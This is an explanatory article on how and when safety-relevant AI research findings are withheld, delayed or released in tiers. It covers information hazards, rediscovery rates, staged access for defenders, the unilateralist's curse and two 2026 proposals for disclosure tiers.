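# Selective release of safety-relevant AI research

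## What it means to release research selectively

Selective release means limiting who can read a research finding, or how much of it they can read, either temporarily or permanently. In most of science, researchers publish their results for anyone to read, check and build on. A few fields make exceptions. People who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maker before the public, and governments keep the designs of nuclear weapons secret. AI research now raises similar problems. A researcher may discover that a model can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work, or that a certain phrasing gets past a chatbot's refusals, and the people who could fix the problem need much the same details as the people who would exploit it. Rules for such cases usually set out tiers, each of which specifies who may read a finding, in what detail and on what conditions.

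AI researchers began to argue about this in earnest in February 2019, when the developer OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. That July, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, warned that a choice between "release" and "don't release" was polarising the field, and set out options in between. In November, *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) called it astounding how unquestioningly researchers had published major advances in faking video. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, then asked about the "offence-defence balance" of a published finding, meaning whether it helps those who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. They noted that much of the debate had borrowed its answers from computer security, where a flaw is often easy to patch, and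 saw no reason to assume that problems in AI would be as easy to fix.

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, tried to put the argument into practice. Its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about each project, including the computing power it took (a clue to what it would cost to copy), and should talk openly about consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early and commend the people who spot them. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have engaged with the risks, and should set up a separate review, with other experts, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full. Keeping the two reviews apart makes sense because authors will admit fewer risks if reviewers punish them for the ones they admit. The Partnership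 also conceded that the field had no agreement on what counts as risky research, which leaves the separate reviewers to decide much of this case by case.

### The four adjustable parts

Researchers can separately choose the content, audience, timing and conditions of a release. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed the first three, and the Partnership on AI added conditions in its guidance on publication norms.

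The content of a machine-learning project is a written account, data, code and often a trained model. Researchers can release each of these whole, in a reduced version or not at all. They might share a dataset large enough to check a score but too small to train a rival system, or describe a result without the steps that led to it. The restricted part is whatever they keep out of the public version. Leaving out the steps is not always enough. The Partnership warns that in some cases merely announcing a new capability could be dangerous.

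The audience is whoever is allowed to read the research. A vetted reader is a person or organization allowed to see the restricted part after a check and under stated conditions. The check can be repeated for every request, but Ovadya and Whittlestone also suggested letting a person who passes a single audit open everything at a given safety level. In a controlled review, qualified people outside the team that produced the research examine the restricted part confidentially, for instance to check the public claims.

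Selective release can involve choosing when each reader gets the research. An embargo holds a finding back until a set date or an event, such as a repair or another group's publication of the same result. In coordinated disclosure, a practice familiar from software security, researchers first tell the people who can fix a weakness, then publish after those people have had time to act.

Conditions are promises a reader makes in return for access, through a licence, a memorandum or a contract. Typical terms forbid sharing the material without permission, or allow its use only for a named purpose. The Partnership admits that these terms may not stop someone willing to break them. They also work best with identifiable readers, so they add little protection to a document that anyone can download.

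### Information hazards and dual-use research

The usual reason for restricting a finding is that it poses an information hazard. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but people can respond by correcting it, which isn't possible when the information is accurate.

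Several of Bostrom's types matter for AI. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a capable person who learns that something is possible may work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points at a potent fact that is already public, so an adversary no longer has to search for it. Removing the technical details from a paper therefore addresses the data hazard but does little to reduce the other two. Ovadya and Whittlestone added the product hazard, meaning software that a person with almost no skill can use for harm as it stands.

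Keeping quiet about a risk can delay other remedies. Researchers who don't discuss voice-cloning scams avoid giving criminals the idea, but telephone companies may not make caller numbers harder to fake until customers are worried. Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal it may conclude that the idea is valuable, and gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

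Dual-use research is a broader notion that AI borrowed mainly from biology. According to BioSpectrum India's *Global guidance framework for responsible use of life sciences* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term for research with a clear benefit that someone could misuse to harm people, animals, agriculture or the environment. Much AI research fits that definition. For example, a program that holds a convincing conversation can comfort people or manipulate them. The label is therefore a reason to examine a finding more closely, but on its own it is a poor reason to withhold it. Researchers also do not reliably apply the label to their own work. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many life scientists may not fully recognise when their work has this potential, so a release rule that depends on authors to flag their own research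 will miss cases.

### Capability findings and safety findings

A capability finding is a result about what an AI system can do, or something dangerous that an AI system has discovered, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that AI models found in 2026. A safety finding is a result about how safe a system is. It may be bad news, such as a flaw in a safeguard, or good news, such as a claim that the risk is low.

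One document often contains both safety findings and information about dangerous capabilities, because the evidence for a safety claim is largely a set of capability measurements. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 participants in 11 countries, counts tests of dangerous capabilities as part of safety research. If a developer reports that its model gives novices no meaningful help with pathogens, the report has to support that claim by describing the tasks, the scores, the questions on which the model did well and what it answered with its safeguards off. A sceptical reader needs these details to check the claim, but the same details would help someone looking for the model's most useful answers.

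*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of release that separate openness about evidence from openness about capability. At one level, authors immediately disclose that a result exists and why they are withholding it, then release the materials later. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which concerns a leading machine-learning conference, would limit the claims that secret evidence can support. Evidence in its most restricted tier could not support a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold. This rule seems right as far as it goes, because without it the most reassuring claims could rest on the evidence that the fewest people have seen.

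Safety findings can also cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defensive knowledge can help attackers, who can learn what to avoid from the design of a detection system. Other safety findings carry little of this risk, and even competitors have a reason to share them. Song and colleagues compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, and suggest carefully defined risk thresholds as one example of what to share.

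### Results, models and trade secrets

Restricting a finding is different from restricting a model, although people often discuss the two together. Anyone who holds a model's file can copy it, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can let customers use it without giving them the file. The developer can then watch what customers do with the model and withdraw a feature that causes problems. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the choices as a gradient from fully closed models, through hosted access, to downloadable and fully open models. Findings are much harder to control, because once readers have understood one, they can pass it on and the author cannot take it back.

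A developer can withhold a model without withholding research results, and vice versa. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, drawing on reporting by Axios, says that a mathematician at the developer Anthropic publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of its model Claude. Google did the reverse in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about the model's safety tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized that delay.

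A laboratory may withhold research to protect itself from competitors or to protect everyone else from hazardous findings. Bostrom calls the first risk an intellectual property hazard and the second an enemy hazard. The Partnership on AI acknowledged in its white paper that outsiders find it difficult to tell a legitimate worry about consequences from the protection of valuable property. Google DeepMind puts a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Researchers also said that the laboratory held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Commercial advantage is enough to explain both the embargo and the withheld papers.

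A rough way to tell whether a developer restricted research for safety or for commercial reasons is to check whether anyone outside the company has seen the restricted part. A developer that fears a hazard has reason to tell the people who could reduce it, including rivals from whom it would want to hide a commercial advantage.

### Who makes the rules

Three kinds of rule-maker decide how findings are released. The developer has the most direct control, and is also the party that a bad result embarrasses. It chooses which tests to run, which employees see the results and whether to publish a paper. Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its controls through stricter internal vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

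A journal or conference controls what it publishes. Its editors can ask for cuts, send a paper to special reviewers or reject it. Publishers in the life sciences have some experience of this, and in September 2025 WHO brought several of them together to compare how they identify and handle worrying papers. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the meeting. But an author whose paper is rejected can still post it on a blog or a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review.

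Governments can influence research through both law and funding. In July 2026, the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) barred federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and grants can include terms on how researchers share information. The government asks much less of journals, saying only that editors "could consider" stricter review. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

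These rule-makers can work against each other. The Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a team that withholds its training data for safety reasons and then loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public.

### One finding, released four ways

A hypothetical case shows what is at stake in choosing which research to release. Before launching a model, a developer asks sixty volunteers with little laboratory training to each write a plan for one difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Half can use the model, while the rest have only a search engine. The volunteers with the model do far better. The developer's report includes this result, the prompts that worked best, the model's answers, and the share of those prompts that the model's safeguards failed to catch.

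If the developer publishes everything, outside scientists can check whether the test was sound, rival companies can run it on their own models, and health officials can learn what to prepare for. But attackers can read it too. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves. The developer can block the published prompts on its own servers, but not on similar models that people have already downloaded.

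With partial publication, the developer releases the result and the test design but withholds the prompts and answers. This still warns lawmakers and the public without giving attackers the instructions, though attackers do learn that asking a model is worthwhile. Independent scientists cannot rerun the test, so they have to trust the developer about the size of the effect. The developer may also misjudge what is safe to publish. In one of the Partnership's scenarios, a student reconstructs a whole system from the parts its makers thought harmless.

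In private sharing, the developer sends the full report only to selected recipients, such as a health-security agency, three rival developers and some companies that make DNA to order. Each can act on it quickly, but any of them could leak it. The public learns nothing, and neither does a capable defender whom the developer forgot to include. Choosing recipients is harder than for a software bug, where one company usually owns the faulty code. Anyone can claim to be working on defences, and checking those claims takes effort. The developer may also find it hard to locate the right people without revealing that there is something to discuss.

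Withholding the report keeps it from attackers and spares the developer some bad headlines and perhaps a delayed launch, but it hurts nearly everyone else. The researchers get no credit. As a partial remedy, the Partnership has suggested that they publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that later proves they had it. Biosecurity experts cannot prepare for a danger nobody has told them about, which is why Transformer argued that news of this kind must reach them and government officials immediately. The protection also lasts only until independent rediscovery, when someone else finds the withheld result on their own. That would take little effort in this case, because anyone can ask the model the same questions once it is on sale.

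## When withholding a finding reduces harm

Withholding a finding reduces harm if attackers lose more from the secrecy than defenders do. Shevlane and Dafoe list questions that an author can ask to make this comparison for a particular result. Their test covers only deliberate misuse and the protection against it. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that fails the test could still deserve publication.

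### What each side gains from publication

Publication gives attackers little if they could have worked out the result alone or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". Even attackers who need the paper may be unable to use it without a large investment in equipment and know-how, though some papers contain everything an attack requires.

Publishing a result most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what an author releases. An insight that only a few of the world's best scientists could have had is new even to very capable attackers, whereas a ready-made program for breaking into a computer helps people with almost no skill. When an AI paper comes with a new idea, code and a trained model, the idea helps strong teams that had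 narrowly missed it, the code helps weaker teams, and the model helps people who could not afford to train their own.

Authors often defend publishing a finding by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because every laboratory could use it, and then all of them would publish. They want authors to ask which decision the whole field should make. That is good advice for someone writing a journal's rules, but it is less useful to a developer who knows that a rival will publish next month, because withholding the finding would delay its release by only a month.

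They also advise authors to judge a whole line of research, not only the current paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics replied that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later research soon began to make such text easier to steer.

A publication can help defenders by suggesting a fix or by alerting them to the problem. The alert is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, and least useful when a technology has one obvious misuse that everyone has already thought of. How much protection follows depends on how many people start working on the problem, whether an effective fix exists and how easily it spreads. For example, a website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, but locksmiths have to replace a faulty lock on each door.

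### Why software may be a poor guide

Software flaws meet nearly all the conditions under which withholding a finding reduces harm. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them anyway. These facts make a reasonable case for coordinated disclosure.

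In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the publishing customs of computer security, but locks are slow and expensive to fix. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

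Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI resembles the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit the way they deal with each other. Criminals once used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "flaw" they exploited was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change.

Detecting AI-generated fakes may not help enough. Researchers at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover and a detector for its output, and found that the articles that got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards. Catching fake voices might mean monitoring ordinary telephone calls. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, so defenders may be the most likely to discover a result independently. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research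 would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

They are right to warn against borrowing a rule from software, but how strongly their argument applies now depends heavily on the kind of AI finding. They wrote in 2020 with fake text and fake voices in mind. Many of the capability findings of 2026 are flaws that AI has discovered in ordinary software, and the software lesson applies directly to these because somebody can write a patch. Their pessimism applies much better to findings about dangerous biology, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against even with a warning.

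Flaws in a model's own safeguards fall between the two. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as with a website, but it is harder to know whether the change has worked. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) lists three things a defender of such a system needs: testing that keeps finding attacks that still work, repairs that deal with the reported attacks, and later changes that don't undo earlier protection. Ordinary software has versions of these problems, but a language model's behaviour varies with context, so there is far more to test.

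The lesson from software security is also less certain than people who apply it to AI tend to assume. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that finding and patching flaws makes software noticeably better. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If so, each patch removes one of a great many flaws, and disclosure helps defenders less than its supporters believe.

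### How long a secret lasts

The value of a delay depends on how soon someone else finds the result. Suppose independent rediscovery happens at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years. The chance that someone else has found the result after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.5*t*). This is 22% after six months, 63% after two years and 92% after five.

Now suppose the author shares the finding only with the people who can fix the problem until they have fixed it. The finding is "exposed" whenever an outsider has it and no fix exists. The table compares the average length of exposure under this approach with the average if the author published on the first day and the fix took just as long.

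| Time needed for a fix | Chance of rediscovery before the fix | Average exposure if withheld | Exposure if published at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | about 3 weeks | 6 months |
| 2 years | 63% | about 9 months | 2 years |
| 5 years | 92% | about 3 years 2 months | 5 years |

Secrecy removes nearly nine-tenths of the exposure when a fix takes six months, but only a little over a third when it takes five years. The longer delay provides more safe time in total, about 22 months compared with five. But at this rate no delay can provide more than two years on average, and the drawbacks of secrecy last as long as the delay does.

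Publishing might also speed up the fix by bringing in more people. To do as well as secrecy, it would have to cut a six-month repair to three weeks, which is rarely plausible, or a five-year repair to a little over three years. The second could easily happen if the problem needs a whole research community and the author had told only a handful of companies. So the case for delay is strongest when a known group can fix the problem in months.

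These figures overstate the risk of secrecy because they count every rediscoverer as an attacker, when many people who find a flaw report it. Leaks would add to the rate. More importantly, the table assumes that someone is working on a fix. If the author tells nobody, the chance of rediscovery rises in the same way, but no fix follows.

The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, and evidence from software suggests that the true figure varies widely. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock* that people rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in their dataset. The share ranged from 10.8% for the browser Chrome to 21.9% for the phone system Android. Even if all the rediscoveries in the dataset had happened within a year, the rate would be only about 0.14. A constant rate is also too simple, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries for both Chrome and Android came in the first month after the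 original disclosure. Several people seem to find some flaws at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or a recent discovery has led them to look in the same place.

AI appears to have strengthened that pattern. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo (Lang, 2026, in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people now report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall, 2026, in a reply under the same title). He gave no time span, but if those repeats all came within three months, the rediscovery rate would be about 1.6 a year, and the chance of rediscovery within six months would be about 56% rather than 22%.

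The Linux project warns in its new documentation that AI-found bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day", according to the Slashdot article *Linus Torvalds*. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds, who leads the project, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

Other researchers probably won't always rediscover a withheld finding quickly. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 AI agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated with each other and agents that worked on separate assignments found surprisingly few of the same flaws. People who ask similar models similar questions will often get the same answers, but organising the search differently can produce different ones. An author estimating how soon others will rediscover a finding should therefore consider how unusual the method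 was. If the finding came from a standard prompt on a public model, others may find it within days.

The location of a flaw may be the part of a finding most worth withholding. Aisle, a security company, gave small, freely downloadable models the particular flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the models "recovered much of the same analysis", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. This shows that small models can explain a flaw once someone has picked it out, but it is weaker evidence that they would have found the same flaw in millions of lines of code.

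### An exclusive window for defenders

Real attackers react to what defenders do, but the analysis so far has treated attacks as random events with a fixed rate. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of how attackers react. In the model, a bank runs software with undiscovered flaws, and both the bank and an attacker search for them. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in.

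In this model, a policymaker sets an exclusive window, during which the bank can use a powerful AI tool and the attacker can't. The policymaker also sets the bank's liability, meaning how much of the harm from a breach it has to pay for. The window gives the bank time to remove flaws, and liability determines how hard it searches for them, because a bank that pays for little of the harm has little reason to look.

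Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of its customers' losses can be better than making it liable for all of them, even though full liability would lead the bank to treat those losses as its own. This is because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has a reason to hurry, so part of the bank's extra spending only makes both sides move faster.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose that a breach would cost society $100 million, and that moving from partial to full liability makes the bank spend another $5 million on defence. If the attacker didn't react, the chance of a breach might fall from 20% to 12%, saving $8 million on average. If the attacker hurries and the chance falls only to 17%, the average saving is $3 million, which is less than the extra $5 million spent on defence.

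The race matters less when the preparation window is longer, because an attacker without the tool can't speed up in response. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the window lengthens, and full liability is best once the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays everyone else's access to the tool, and that delay can make a shorter window with partial liability the better choice.

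When the policymaker chooses liability and timing together, the best policy may be withholding, staged access or immediate release, depending largely on the value of wide availability. As that value rises, the case grows stronger for a short window and weak liability, and eventually for immediate release. Withholding is the natural choice when wide availability has little value compared with the breaches it would cause. Staged access suits the cases in between, where the bank can remove many flaws during the window but the public would lose a lot if the window never closed. Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, although the window need not be longer.

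These results depend on several assumptions. The bank must start with little exposure to attack, and Gans does not extend the policy conclusions to a bank that starts with a great deal. The attacker must not have the tool during the window. The bank must be able to repair what it finds, which would be optimistic for an old system that is risky to change. The case for partial liability also depends on the attacker anticipating the repairs, but a criminal who tries the same trick on thousands of banks may not study any one of them that closely.

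*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which starts from the fact that a defender has more steps to complete than an attacker, since someone must build and test a patch. For illustration, suppose AI cuts the search for a flaw from ten days to one. An attacker who needs two more days to use the flaw then finishes in three days instead of twelve, while a defender who needs twenty more days to build and test a patch finishes in twenty-one instead of thirty. The attacker is now four times as fast, and the defender less than one and a half times as fast.

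Early access gives defenders a head start that compensates for that difference, and it was the laboratory's best choice in 80–95% of the model's runs. Those percentages are only somewhat reliable because language models estimated the inputs, but the argument about extra steps doesn't depend on them.

### What happened when some defenders went first

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than public ones at finding software flaws. This arrangement was close to Gans's exclusive window. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those companies mainly with Chinese technology companies, which could not obtain the model.

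The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

Mosk reads this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did. The result is encouraging, but the number of exploited flaws did not change, and doubling the disclosures while attacks stay level would by itself halve the share exploited. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers had fewer flaws to use. Mosk also cannot observe whether customers installed the patches, and Anthropic did not choose the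 companies at random.

Many of the project's findings may also have remained private. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Attackers had exploited one of the 126.

The limited release also affected independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and did not receive the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the benefit therefore reached companies outside the project. Companies in China and Russia still did not have the strongest tool, which Mosk counts as a drawback of the arrangement.

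### From tools to findings

Gans and Mosk both study access to a tool, so their results apply only partly to findings. A developer may be able to keep attackers away from its tool, but it cannot stop others from making the same discovery. If each finding is rediscovered at a rate of 0.5 a year, about one in five findings withheld for six months would be rediscovered within that time. The proportion could be much higher for software flaws found by AI.

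Attackers also have no reason to hurry when a researcher privately tells a company about a flaw, because they don't know that a repair is coming. By contrast, everyone knew about Project Glasswing because Anthropic announced it. A public notice that details will follow in three months could start the race that Gans describes, especially if it names the affected product. A patch can start the same race. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to work backwards from a patch to an attack, and takes this as a reason for everyone to install patches at the same time.

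The largest difference is that many findings have nobody in the bank's position. A software company owns its code, can repair it and can be liable if it doesn't. The same is roughly true of a developer whose chatbot has a faulty safeguard. But if the finding is that a model can help novices grow a virus, health agencies, hospitals and companies that make DNA each hold a small part of the remedy. A window before full release gives them time to act, but making any one of them liable would do little to make the others use it. Gans's case for staged access is therefore fairly convincing for software flaws and much less so for biological risks.

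### One publisher is enough

All of this assumes that one group controls whether the finding is released. Often several groups have it, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much publication even if every group means well.

In one model, each group separately estimates the net benefit of publication and publishes if its estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but are right on average. Suppose the true value is −1, meaning publication would do harm, and the errors are typically about 1 in size. A single group then has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With more groups, the finding is released if even the most optimistic group's estimate is positive, so the chance of release rises to about half with four groups and 82% with ten.

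After OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, hoping to show that a determined attacker could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the students criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by comparing it with software disclosure, where delays are often only about a month.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block publication, the most pessimistic person decides, and useful findings stay secret. A company that requires approval from its lawyers, security team and communications office has this problem even if none of them wants to hide anything.

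Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups can share and discuss their evidence, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself be the risk. Each group can also allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. Under one set of assumptions, each of four groups should publish only if its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. Finally, the groups can agree to follow a common decision, such as a majority vote or the rules of an existing institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference could agree on guidelines.

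One reply is that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only people who act on their first impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a careful researcher would wonder why nobody else had published and whether the others had seen a danger. In its example, 15 researchers have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each one who favours publication publishes with a probability of only about 15%.

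If everyone reasons carefully, a harmful paper appears about 43% of the time by the post's formula, compared with 99% if everyone acts on first impressions. Careful reasoners also fail to release a good paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time if their errors were independent, but researchers who have read the same papers and work for similar companies may well make the same mistake.

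A second reply is that independent action has done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people who want restraint should point to specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that history may not support their principle. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember, and that independent action may once have been needed to offset strong pressure to conform. The request for specific harms is reasonable in any case, because the concern that somebody might be too optimistic applies to every paper, and a developer could use it to suppress an embarrassing safety finding.

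Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions usually contain the damage. A chemist with a promising but possibly harmful malaria drug should pass it on, because it will be tested for years before any patient takes it. The curse matters most where such later checks are missing, which he expects with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought that future AI would involve all three. Publishing a software flaw leaves some check in place, since the maker can still patch it. There is almost no check after someone publishes instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, so the people who hold them have much more reason to decide together whether to release them.

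## How findings are sorted into tiers

Two proposals from 2026, neither of them in use yet, describe in detail how to decide which release tier an AI research finding belongs in. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by Varad Vishwarupe and three colleagues at the University of Oxford, covers papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, covers safety research more widely, including work inside companies.

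### What an author hands in

Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors would list every safety claim in the paper in a claim inventory. For each claim, they would give its scope, name the material a reader would need to check it, request a tier and explain what remains uncertain. To make the scope specific, they would state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which filters and monitoring were running, and how real use might differ. If a developer tests a model with its refusals weakened, for example, the result may not hold for the product on sale.

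Most authors would answer only one screening question, whether the paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A test score counts as a safety claim only when authors use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that a model is ready for release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

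Authors could get around that definition by testing a smaller model or leaving out the conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore include any paper that reports a test for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. These papers would also need uncertainty ranges for their numbers. The screening question takes minutes, while a full inventory may take several hours.

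### Three tiers for NeurIPS

The public tier is the default. Authors who want one of the others have to justify it in writing.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Test questions, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute for it, the model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Whatever the evidence would ordinarily support |
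| Controlled | Publication would create a material risk, but confidential review is feasible | To a confidential panel or approved auditors: private access to the material. To the public: a summary of methods and results, reasons for the redactions, and the scope of the review | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim, the reasons for the restriction, and why neither of the other tiers would work | Background or description only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

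The main idea is in the last column: a claim gets weaker as its evidence becomes harder to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling". A restricted claim can stay in the paper as context, but a paper whose main result depends on one would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS. Readers cannot tell a sound secret test from a poor one, so this applies even to a developer with a good reason for secrecy. That may seem unfair, since secrecy does not make a test less sound.

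Ordinary reviewers would check the requested tier when a paper arrives. From the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine controlled material, starting with at most five papers per conference. Its members would be staff of national AI safety institutes and academics without recent funding from a leading AI company. An appendix also allows members from independent testing organisations such as METR, although the main text leaves them out. Members would not review papers by anyone they had written a paper with in the past five years. A single specialist could review controlled material unrelated to weapons, hacking, deception or systemic risk.

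The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim, and the paper would carry a label showing which kind of review it had. If the panel thought the material harmless enough to publish, it could move the paper to the public tier. Authors who refused this move would have to accept a weaker claim, and authors who had asked for secrecy in bad faith would have their paper rejected. Authors could appeal through the conference's existing process, with one extra panel meeting to hear their case on the tier. Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time.

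### The disclosure ladder and its committee

Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- **Public:** authors release the code, the tests, the overall results and, as far as the law allows, the data.
- **Public with redactions:** authors remove sensitive prompts, model files or attack details and record why.
- **Controlled access:** vetted readers, such as people repeating the experiment, get the sensitive material under agreed terms.
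- **Delayed release:** authors announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen or a remedy exists.

The model for this is the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug.

Every restriction needs approval from a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a five-part form that states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the harm, which tier applies, and when the committee will reconsider. The last part can be a date or a condition, such as the release of a fix. If any part is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction.

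The committee then records the level, the re-evaluation date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed in a public log. Anyone can file a challenge on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee isn't independent enough, or that the restriction has stayed in place past its re-evaluation date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. But the log doesn't have to include the committee's account of the threat, so challengers may be arguing against reasoning they haven't seen.

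The log also creates a risk that Navaie plays down. An entry saying that a company has withheld prompts about growing viruses is itself an idea hazard, though he holds that announcing a restriction does not defeat it.

### Who decides, and what the public learns

The NeurIPS panel is more independent than Navaie's committee, where the researcher who wants the restriction has a seat. A company's own safety team can replace the committee's outside expert if the subject involves proprietary knowledge, and the safety reviewer must be independent of the study but can work for the company. For routine research, the whole committee could therefore consist of employees. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk require a named external reviewer, and claims used to justify deployment require a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to a hospital's ethics board.

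But the NeurIPS panel can judge only what authors submit to it, so it would never review a safety report that a developer publishes on its own website. Navaie's committee could review that report, because the procedure does not depend on a conference.

The public would learn from the panel's statement how far to trust a claim. A log entry would show that something is missing, who agreed to withhold it and when to ask again, but not whether the claim is true. Vishwarupe and colleagues set no re-evaluation dates, so material could stay secret long after the danger has passed.
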